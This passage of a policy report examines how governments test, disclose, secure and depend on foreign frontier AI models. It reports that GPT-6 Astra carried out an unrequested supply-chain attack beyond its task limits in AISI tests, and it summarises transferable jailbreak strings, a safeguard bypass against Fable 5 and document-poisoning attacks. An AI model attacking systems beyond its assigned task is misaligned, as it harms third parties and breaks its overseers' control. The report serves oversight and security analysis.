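Small samples are more of a problem for measuring progress. By July the best closed models were finishing 6 or 7 of 10 attempts in the assessment that compared them with Kimi K3. If two equally capable models had 10 successes between them in 20 attempts, chance alone would split those successes three to seven, or more unevenly, about 18% of the time. The models probably did improve between April and July, but these results alone aren't enough to establish it.

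To test what GPT-6 Astra does without being asked, AISI gave a pre-release version a task in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, tampering with software to reach the systems of the people who use that software. The attack's targets were outside the limits of the task. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was 6.3%.

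Astra completed the attack between four and five times as often, but this doesn't mean it was that much more willing to attack. The completion rate is a product of two others:

completed attacks = share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed

If both models tried the attack in 40% of runs, Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, and the whole difference came from skill. At the other extreme, the two might have been equally skilled, with Astra trying far more often. A government needs to know which is closer to the truth, because a more willing model needs different training, while a more skilled one mainly needs stronger barriers around it. The models' reasoning and records of their failed attempts would help to settle this.

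The figures also describe the model without some of the protections in OpenAI's product, so ordinary ChatGPT users face a lower risk. They are more relevant to an agency that installs a company's model on its own network and has to rebuild the filters around it. AISI published the results on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra, so an agency that relied on them would have had to wait that long before deciding whether to use the model.

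### Time and staff

Thirty days is a short time to examine a new model, especially for a small agency with several models to test at once. If each of CAISI's five partner companies submitted a new model every two months, CAISI would receive 30 models a year. At 30 days each, it would be testing two or three at any moment. Its whole budget would come to about $333,000 per model, and that would also have to cover salaries and the agency's other work.

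Computing is a small part of the cost of some tests. AISI estimates that each attempt at its simulated network costs about $85, so ten attempts would cost about $850. Paying people to design realistic tests, build the simulated systems and interpret what the model did costs much more. Testers also have to build harder tests as models improve, because they can't tell which new models are more dangerous by using a network that all of them can take over.

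Agents add to this work. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task as simple as booking a flight. Older methods check whether the agent booked the right flight, but someone has to examine every step to find out whether it made a serious mistake along the way. A month of testing can produce far more records of these steps than a small team can read, so testers may need another AI model to search them and people to check that model's judgements.

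Government pay makes it hard to recruit such people. New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the maximum for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times as much, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. Researchers who move into government can also have conflicts of interest if they own shares in AI companies.

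### Models that no outsider sees

Companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and may never release some. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) gave the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition but would not be public for months. The paper acknowledges that some delay is useful, since developers need time for safety tests. But a model that speeds up AI research gives its owner an advantage over competitors, which is a reason to keep it private for longer.

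Delaney and Acharya worry about theft and sabotage. A foreign government that steals an internal model could get ahead of its rivals, who already have the public ones. A saboteur might corrupt an internal model that helps train its successors, and the flaw could spread to later models before any outsider had tested the first. Delaney and Acharya doubt that companies will spend enough on prevention, because strict security slows research and some security work also benefits competitors.

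*Under the Radar*, a paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, describes a gap in the government's new rules. Executive Order 14409 gives the government early access to models that a developer plans to release, so a company could use a model internally for months without submitting it. The order mentions models "under development" but doesn't make clear whether officials may test them or at what stage. The paper reports that internal models at leading companies were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026.

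The export controls that Commerce placed on two Anthropic models in June 2026 had a similar gap. They reportedly named Mythos 5 and Fable 5 but no successor. Foreign employees barred from using Mythos 5 might therefore have been free to use a better model. The institute cites reports that Anthropic finished training a successor late that month, but doesn't establish who used it.

A 30-day window might cover little of the period before a model's release, as OpenAI's o3 illustrates. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it four months later. If the order had existed then, and OpenAI had released o3 to partners and the public at the same time, the government would have gained access about three months after the announcement. Earlier access would have let officials learn sooner about the risks inside OpenAI, but they would have had to test again before the public launch because OpenAI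 changed the model in the meantime.

If task length doubles every four months, a two-month lead gives a modest average gap of about 1.4 times. The lead would matter much more if the newer model had just gained an ability that the older one lacked, such as taking over a whole network.

### Duties to disclose

The America First Policy Institute proposes three ways to close the gap. The agencies could interpret the existing voluntary framework as covering internal models. The president could require companies to give the NSA, the Treasury and other agencies access to these models. Or companies could report regularly, perhaps monthly, on what their best internal models can do, how much computing power they use and what weaknesses they have.

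The institute would apply the rule to any model that equals or beats the company's previous best on the government's classified cyber tests. A company can't run tests it isn't allowed to see, so it won't know when the rule covers a model. Either cleared employees must run the tests inside the company, or the government must examine models before anyone knows whether they are covered. The institute's second option partly allows for this by including models that are "likely to become covered if tested".

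Monthly reports would be easier to introduce, but officials would mostly rely on the companies' own measurements. Officials could still use the reports to decide which models to ask for. Delaney and Acharya recommend a similar combination of compulsory reporting on internal models and security plans with voluntary CAISI tests that start earlier in development.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, already requires large developers to send the state's emergency office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law does not give the state copies of those models to check the companies' conclusions.

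The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November 2026, would go further for models that companies plan to deploy. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before their first release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed the deadline.

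The bill would give officials a legal right to some of the training information that voluntary testers may not receive. It would apply again after a substantial modification, which matters because a small update can change a model's behaviour. It would cover internal models only if "deployment" includes use by a company's own staff. It would also make the shortage of testers more serious, because if an overworked agency missed its deadline, the model would be allowed through without a finished review.

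### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside a company could see models during training and watch how staff use them, without waiting for the company to submit them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord whose safeguards include independent external evaluators. According to ABP Live's *AI Gets New Name*, the accord is voluntary and leaves much of the monitoring to the companies.

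Embedded evaluators will learn little if they see only finished reports. Bill Wright of Everpure, a data storage company, argues in MeriTalk's *Trump’s AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* that auditors need records of the training data, how a model changed over time and what it did after deployment. His company would profit from customers keeping more records, but the experiment by Marks and colleagues supports his point about training data.

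The greater difficulty is that a company can limit what its evaluators see or stop using them. Evaluators may also become sympathetic, after long contact, to the people they are supposed to check. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at American nuclear power plants, has dealt with similar risks by employing the inspectors itself and limiting how long each one can stay at a plant. Government evaluators at AI companies could work the same way, but this would need a law or binding agreement.

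Private evaluators also can't replace government ones in some areas. Gottheimer argues that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances for national security reviews. An evaluator without clearance can't check a model's advice on weapons against classified information. But government testers may lack the daily contact with engineers that embedded evaluators would have, so officials would benefit from receiving those evaluators' findings directly.

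### A national AI laboratory

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a National AI Laboratory. It would be a federally funded research and development centre. A university, company or nonprofit runs such a centre for the government, as Caltech runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The centre can pay more than the civil service and could also attract researchers by letting them publish.

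The laboratory would study existing models and might train small ones for experiments, but it wouldn't build a frontier model. It would develop better tests, look for hidden flaws, and advise on which models or chips need export controls. The Federation describes a prototype with dozens of staff that would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it points to Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. Even that budget is less than a fifth of the $700 million estimated earlier for one large training run.

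The laboratory would help the government understand models as well as test them. Researchers who train small models and publish their work learn why a training method produces a particular behaviour, which an agency that runs a fixed set of tests may never find out. But the researchers could miss behaviour that appears only in very large models. The laboratory would also have no power to make a company hand over a model, so it would need a disclosure law or good relations with developers.

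Recent centres of this kind took about 18 months to set up, and AI companies might replace their models several times in that period. The Federation of American Scientists' plan to have existing centres check the NSA's tests could start sooner. The Federation's two proposals differ somewhat on whether those centres are suitable. The NSA plan lists the Software Engineering Institute as a qualified assessor, while the laboratory proposal describes the institute's AI work as too focused on defence for a comprehensive evaluation of frontier models. Both can be right, because Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber abilities, which are close to the institute's existing expertise.

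### Customer or examiner?

People who want governments to use frontier models widely can argue that officials will never understand a technology they don't work with. This argument has a good deal of truth. The Pentagon found out how deeply Claude was embedded in its systems when it tried to remove it, and the staff who complained about GenAI.mil discovered its missing connections by using it. Laboratory tests might not reveal either problem. An outside tester also can't easily judge how a model performs with secret data and overworked staff.

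But a government that buys a model mostly learns about the product. The Pentagon used Claude for well over a year, but its officials have published nothing about the model's dangers comparable to AISI's tests. When Michael compared Claude with its replacements, he relied on users' impressions. AISI is not a major buyer of frontier models, yet it measured Mythos Preview's ability to take over a network and discovered Astra's unrequested attacks. It could do this because developers gave it unreleased models and switched off safeguards, which an ordinary customer can't expect.

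The British government buys commercial AI, using Claude in GOV.UK Chat and OpenAI's models in Consult. AISI's example shows that the people who examine a model needn't be the ones who buy it. But AISI may benefit from what other departments learn, so its example doesn't prove that a state could understand AI without using any.

A large customer can also demand access that a small testing agency can only request. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that companies were proposing safety measures in August to keep receiving federal contracts. This suggests the prospect of sales gives the government some influence over testing. That influence is greatest before the government depends on the product, because a threat to stop buying is less credible once thousands of people need the model for their work.

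That dependence is the main reason to doubt a customer's judgement. A ministry that has built its systems around a model has an incentive not to conclude that the model is unsafe. A dispute with the developer can bias its judgement the other way. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a security risk after a dispute over contract terms, and two courts disagreed about whether it was punishing the company. Outsiders can't easily tell whether officials based such a decision on the model or on their relationship with the developer, which is a problem even if the officials acted honestly.

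The NSA has a different conflict of interest. It both collects foreign intelligence and protects American systems, so it may want to use the same hacking abilities it is supposed to assess in models. Early access under Executive Order 14409 could serve both purposes. The agency therefore has a reason to seek access to as many models as possible, and perhaps to keep the most useful findings to itself.

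Governments can reduce these conflicts by separating the officials who test models from those who buy them. In 1983 Congress created a Pentagon office to judge how well new weapons work, separate from the officials who buy them, and to report to Congress every year. Formal separation doesn't guarantee much, though. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 46 people. NSPM-11 already lets agencies test a model from a company they have banned, so testers needn't lose access when agencies stop buying.

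AISI's record suggests that such a separation can work. It published the Astra results even though the British government uses OpenAI's models and had signed a partnership with the company in 2025. CAISI stopped publishing, but there is no public sign that a purchase was the reason. Even an examiner that buys nothing can lose its independence to the politicians who oversee it.

AISI's need for access to the next model may also influence its judgement more than British purchases do. A developer that considered an AISI publication unfair could lawfully refuse to submit its next model. AISI might therefore soften its reports to keep its access, and readers would have no way of knowing. A legal right to examine models, like the one the American bill would give the NSA, would remove much of this pressure, but Britain would have trouble enforcing such a right against a company that could keep its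 unreleased models in the United States.

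## Can secure government AI also be transparent?

AISI published its findings about GPT-6 Astra. The NSA tests models for similar abilities, but its standard is secret and it doesn't have to release the results. A system can therefore be transparent to only some groups. For example, an agency may log every question its analysts ask a model while the legislature doesn't know the model exists.

The agency needs to know how a model behaves before relying on it, and evaluators need enough access to find its faults. Legislators and judges need to know what officials use it for and whether the law allows that use. Members of the public may want to know whether a model was used in refusing them a visa. The table shows what each group can usually see, though contracts and secrecy rules can change that access.

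| | Agency | Evaluators | Legislators and courts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial service | Its own questions and answers, and the supplier's documents | The public product, and unreleased versions if the supplier agrees | The contract and the agency's records; the company may claim trade secrecy | The same or a similar product, and the company's safety reports |
| Air-gapped copy | All use on its network, but rarely the inner workings | Cleared testers only, within the supplier's terms | Cleared staff and committee members; judges in private | The commercial version, but not the government's settings or uses |
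| Government-held open weights | The weights, its own adaptation and all use | Anyone can test the base model; cleared testers can examine a secret adaptation | The agency's records, subject to classification | The base model only |
| State-trained model | Everything, including the training data and failed attempts | Whatever the state permits | The agency's records, with no supplier's trade secrets in the way | Everything, as with Apertus, or nothing |

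The public learns about many government AI systems mainly through their commercial versions. When Microsoft put GPT-5.2 on classified clouds, outsiders could still test the commercial GPT-5.2 and learn something about the model government analysts were using. Such tests become less informative as an agency removes safeguards, adds its own filters or trains the model on secret data. Separation therefore reduces what the public knows, even if officials are no more secretive than before.

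### Trade secrets and state secrets

AI companies conceal their training data and methods mainly to stay ahead of competitors. A government that trained its own model would have no such reason and could publish everything. But the governments most worried about dependence want models for defence and intelligence work, where classification rules apply. If they leave a commercial supplier, they may therefore classify the same kinds of information that the supplier kept as trade secrets.

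State secrecy is harder for outsiders to get past than corporate secrecy, because leaking classified information is a crime and there is no commercial version to test. But legislators may be better off with a government agency, because they can question its head in private and cut its budget, which they can't do to a company.

When a government examines a company's model, both kinds of secrecy can apply at once. Executive Order 14409 lets developers submit models under nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). On 1 September, the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies to obtain the text of the resulting framework, the names of participants and the legal basis (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

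On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), from a small news site, describes the government's index of them. One record is the seven-page framework, another is a draft executive order, and the other 28 are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government cited both national security and commercial confidentiality in withholding the messages, because it had drawn the names from companies' customer lists.

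The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* confirms the refusal and reports that it came despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons by early November.

Civilian testing had been more open, but only because officials chose to publish. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic didn't provide for public transparency. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the new order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI still published its results on the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, so the instruction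 must have had exceptions or been relaxed.

### The missing definition

The order does not define "covered frontier model" and leaves the threshold to a classified benchmark. A good argument for keeping the tests secret is that classification stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026) accepts this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, despite opposing much of the order. Semafor's *View* adds that early knowledge of a model's hacking abilities could help the government in attack and defence, which would be a reason to keep it private.

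These reasons don't justify hiding the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works". Publishing how long a review takes, or that a company has the right to challenge the result, wouldn't help anyone write an exploit.

A White House official answered that "just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). By October the government was citing national security to withhold the framework itself. Officials may have classified it by then, but the change in their explanation makes it harder to tell whether they are protecting a secret or avoiding criticism.

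Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in August that the definition covered closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art". Open models were exempt, although The Daily Signal reported a day later that officials were considering adding them. The Federation of American Scientists warns that developers can't check whether the NSA applies the secret benchmark consistently across firms, which gives them less reason to take part.

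Outsiders can't compile a list of reviewed models, because neither the government nor the companies have to disclose that a review took place, as CBS News reports. The public knows about the review of GPT-6 Astra because Sam Altman mentioned it.

Export controls show that a government can publish a threshold and keep its tests secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American rules have long given public figures for encryption strength or hardware speed, so exporters knew when they needed a licence. For AI, she suggests a public measure of computing power or capability that triggers a classified test. A computing threshold would be easy to check but could miss a small model with unusual hacking skill. A capability threshold would catch it but reveal more about the government's concerns.

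### NSPM-11 and EPIC's objections

NSPM-11, the June memorandum on AI in national security, is public, but it ordered a classified annex "to address sensitive national security issues". Officials don't appear to have announced whether they finished it by the September deadline. The annex might contain only technical details, or it might qualify the public rules. President Biden's 2024 memorandum also had a classified annex.

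Biden's memorandum also came with a public framework. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil liberties group, objects mainly to the framework's removal. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the framework banned some uses of AI, listed others that needed extra scrutiny, and set minimum practices for managing risk. NSPM-11 rescinded it without putting anything equally specific in its place.

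EPIC also objects to a reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional rights protect noncitizens in the United States as well. A memorandum can't take those rights away, and the same passage requires agencies to respect the Constitution. In practice, though, an agency writing detailed rules might copy the narrower wording.

The administration's answer is section 2(d) of the White House text, which forbids national security bodies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for these obligations "at every level of command". Section 3(c) also called for a policy on governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements, and that policy was not due until three months after EPIC wrote.

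Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes the same memorandum as adding restraints. He compares it with Trump's hands-off policies of 2025, whereas EPIC compares it with Biden's framework, so they disagree less than it seems. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, and someone harmed by a breach can't use the memorandum in court because it creates no enforceable rights (section 7(c)). EPIC's objection therefore stands unless the new policy contains specific limits, and outsiders can't check whether it does if officials keep it secret.

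### Redbox's public record

Britain has a public format for describing government algorithms, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. DSIT's *Redbox*, published in April 2025, is the record for the civil service chatbot that closed later that year. It lists the models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, and says that the chatbot kept users' data in Britain for 30 days and that even administrators couldn't read it. It also reports that testers had tried to break into the system, describes two risks from the team's list, and gives the location of the source code.

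The record is much less informative about the companies involved. The team answered "No" to the question about external suppliers, although Redbox ran on Amazon's cloud and sent queries to other companies' models. They may have taken the question to mean outside help in building the tool. Because of that answer, the fields for suppliers' roles and data access are marked "N/A", so readers can't learn what the companies could do with civil servants' text.

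The record mostly refers readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's own pages for details of the models' design. Its performance section gives no scores, only the statement that Redbox "passed testing by the i.AI team". Publishing the code made the government's part of the tool transparent, but not the models it mainly relied on. The record also describes the tool at one point in time, although the team updated it more than once a week.

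Since 2024, central government departments have had to publish such records for tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them. Redbox did neither, so i.AI probably disclosed more than the rules required. Other departments were slower to publish. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), found only 33 published records as of January 2025.

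### Does openness improve security?

Supporters of openness argue that more people can find and report flaws when the code is public. Opponents reply that attackers can read it too. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the computer scientist Ross Anderson showed that the two effects can cancel out. In large programs with many obscure flaws, an attacker's chance of finding one in the next hour is roughly

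K ÷ t

where t is the number of hours defenders have already spent finding and fixing flaws, and K is a constant for the program. Suppose that publishing the code makes every hour of searching three times as productive for both sides. The attacker's chance triples, but the defenders have done the equivalent of 3t hours of work, so the result is 3K ÷ 3t, which is again K ÷ t.

The balance depends on whether defenders examine the code and whether users install the fixes. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, remained in public code for about two years before researchers reported it in 2014. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logins were taking half a second too long and traced the delay to a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool. He found it before most Linux systems had adopted the affected version, and access to the code helped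 him. But the attacker had planted the backdoor by contributing to the open project for two years and winning its maintainer's trust.

Secrecy has also failed badly. For years the NSA kept a Windows flaw secret so it could use the flaw for spying. Someone stole its tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in 2017, and criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. The Congressional Research Service sees a similar risk in Executive Order 14409, because a central government store of sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

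These cases support publishing the software around a model when a department will pay people to review the code and can install fixes quickly. A small government tool can't count on volunteers to review it. Redbox's team commissioned its own security test, and the tool's public record lists no flaws reported by outsiders.

Published weights are a greater security risk than published code. Developers can fix a software flaw by changing a few lines, but they may need to retrain a model to correct bad behaviour, and they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Attackers can also use published weights to develop attacks on closed models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used open-weight models to find strings of text that made models answer requests they were trained to refuse. The same strings worked on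 closed models, for about half of the harmful requests to GPT-4 but only about 2% of those to Claude 2.

That experiment also supports openness, because the researchers needed the weights to find the weakness and warned the companies before publishing. The models tested are old, and later safeguards may resist the same strings. But an agency that builds on an open-weight model should assume its adversaries have the same base model. They could use it to design a document that misleads the agency's copy, then leave the document where an analyst is likely to collect it. If the agency kept its own changes to the model secret, this would be harder, though the attack's transfer to GPT-4 suggests secrecy wouldn't always prevent it.

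### Arrangements that could serve both aims

Some existing arrangements let outsiders check part of a system without revealing its most sensitive details.

| Arrangement | In force | National security systems |
|---|---|---|
| Public methods, private questions | AISI publishes its testing software, Inspect, and some results | NSPM-11 orders standard methods but requires publication only "where appropriate" |
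| Cleared auditors | Inspectors general at American agencies | Included |
| Reports to legislators | General duty to inform Congress's intelligence committees | Included, mostly in secret |
| Public use inventories | Most American civilian agencies, and British departments for some tools | Exempt |

Keeping test questions private stops developers from training on them. Outside researchers can still judge whether the published testing method makes sense, but they can't confirm that officials applied it properly, so an auditor with a security clearance would need to repeat some of the tests.

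The Federation of American Scientists proposes that outside research centres audit the NSA's work. The centres would report whether each model exceeded the threshold, fell below it or gave an unclear result. The Federation estimates that the first year would cost $30 million to $75 million. It also wants the criteria for trusted partners to be published, and cites a cyber defence partnership that CISA started in 2021 without published criteria. CISA's advisers later told the agency to clarify how organisations could join.

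Hickok notes that the executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role. The office can still audit agencies under its general powers, although intelligence agencies have often resisted it. In August, a group of senators asked for a public framework in law and, within 30 days, an unclassified explanation of current policy, "with a classified annex if necessary" (U.S. Senate, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill De Mooy describes, would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about serious incidents.

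Governments could also register AI systems without making the entries public. The European Union's AI Act will require police and border agencies to enter high-risk systems in a database section that only the European Commission and national supervisors can read. Supervisors could then find out that a system exists without alerting the people it is used to investigate. But the Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

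American inventories have a similar gap. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21 (2025) requires agencies to list their uses of AI every year and publish a version of the list, but it exempts the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. The exemption depends on the organisation rather than the sensitivity of the work, so it covers a chatbot that drafts routine emails on GenAI.mil as well as a model that sorts intelligence. The Pentagon could publish an inventory of GenAI.mil's main uses without describing anything on a classified network, and it already tells reporters how many agents its staff have built and what the popular ones do.

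## What can governments do without a frontier developer at home?

Most governments have no frontier developer within their jurisdiction, so they buy from foreign companies whose own governments can forbid the sale. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign users from Anthropic's two newest models, although Anthropic wanted to keep serving those users.

### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and repairing software flaws. The Next Web (2026) reports that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme before the shutdown.

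On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model. The order included foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models kept working.

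Commerce acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the problem, replied that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could do the same. According to another report, officials also feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Tech Policy Press notes that this claim rests on a single source.

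The US government restored access in stages. On 26 June Commerce let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to approved partners, all American organisations. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed a licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access to Mythos 5 for its international partners.

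To settle the matter, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised the American government earlier access to important models, staff to help with testing, and computing power for research. The announcement contained no comparable promise to any other government.

Fable 5 became unavailable after three days on sale, so few organisations can have come to depend on it. The European Union lost more. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the offer lapsed within days. Techzine reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its invitation to Glasswing, while some earlier members kept an older version of Mythos.

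### Did Commerce have the power?

The Commerce Department imposed the ban through an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations covers items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which makes it an odd basis for a ban that also applied to Canadians.

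More basically, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a company probably exports nothing when its model answers a foreigner's question. Within the United States, the rules cover the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but a Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export.

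Commerce's best reply is that a rival could copy much of a model's ability by distilling its answers. But the regulations exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic and called the legal authority plausible. He has suggested that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, though Commerce's letter restricted only the models.

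Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which made the case much less urgent. The order rested on a weak legal theory but still cut off foreign users, because Anthropic complied before disputing it.

### Depending on a foreign state

A government can ask its supplier for notice, compensation or a replacement, but their contract can't override American export law. Microsoft has promised European customers that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. This promise is useful, but Microsoft would still have to obey such an order until a judge blocked it.

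Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, warns against treating the June order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. The first two weeks support him, since the order named no ally and Americans lost access too. The partial reopening on 26 June is harder to reconcile with his view, because officials had to choose who would get Mythos 5 first and chose only Americans. The White House's short-lived request in September to keep new models from AISI also put Americans first. Neither episode proves hostility to allies, but whatever Washington's motive, a ministry in Paris still loses access to the model.

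Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, faults the United States for having no standard process for judging a model's risks and no remedy milder than a shutdown. A better process would help foreign users even if the US government never promised them anything.

### Who decides on access

In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that Washington increasingly treats access to frontier models as a matter of national security, and that this leaves a few officials and companies to decide who gets access, using criteria nobody else can see. She expects this to lead to fragmentation, exclusion and capture.

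Access is already fragmented. Each developer sets its own access tiers for security researchers, some of whom don't understand what kind of access they have. The EU's code of practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define it. Companies are also reluctant to open their models to the EU's AI Office because the office also regulates them.

Countries excluded from American models may build their own or turn to Chinese open-weight ones, as Singapore did when it built on Qwen. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* cites night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption as earlier cases in which strict American controls encouraged buyers to go elsewhere.

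Hurel uses "capture" to mean that the government can shape what a company offers because each company negotiates with it alone. A firm that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply-chain risk cannot easily refuse "voluntary" early access.

She proposes published standards that define levels of access, set criteria for trusted partners and put time limits on government previews. She contrasts the secret American threshold with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office public legal powers to request information and evaluate models. Common standards would make informal pressure easier to resist, but they wouldn't have stopped the June order, because a company can't cite an industry standard against a binding export control.

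### What national programmes have built

Governments increasingly wanted independence in AI well before June. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) describes governments seeking "sovereign AI", meaning national AI capability that depends less on foreigners. It reports roughly 40 government-backed projects in 2024 and nearly 130 by January 2026.

That count grew into an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) covers projects outside the United States and China that build domestic infrastructure, models or datasets. The first edition included 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by one of the index's authors. The total has since passed 170.

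Most of these projects still depend on foreign companies. According to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, more than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. American companies therefore take part in about half of all the projects. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that NVIDIA supplies chips to 52% of the infrastructure projects.

CNAS (2026) found that most national models with a disclosed base are adapted from foreign open-weight models, and that three-fifths of those bases are American. Meta's Llama is the most common base.

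The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37% since April. Governments may be relying more on domestic firms or disclosing less about their suppliers. The index counts projects without measuring what they can do, so a country with many projects may still be unable to replace an American model.

### What is within reach

Woodward and Rogoyski, writing in August 2026, argue that governments should treat sovereignty as a matter of degree. A state can control where a model runs, how officials use it, what data it handles and which laws apply, even if a foreign company trained it. The table gives their rough cost estimates for a state that starts with little.

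| Capability | What the state gets | Cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Domestic machines running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government withdraws a model |
| Data and governance | Control of national data and legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreigners can see sensitive data |
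| National models | Open-weight models adapted to local languages and needs | Under $10 million each | Companies neglect small markets |
| Evaluation and talent | Independent tests and people able to run the systems | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Officials can't judge what they buy |

Almost no country can train models at the pace of the leading developers. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and will pass $1 billion by 2027. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI.

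A patient state could still build an older model cheaply. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so after two years the same result takes

2^(−24/8) = 1/8

of the original computing. The $700 million training run estimated earlier would then cost about $90 million. The state would own a model as good as the frontier had been two years before, which could sort security alerts and review code but might not match an attacker's newest tools.

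### The layered strategy

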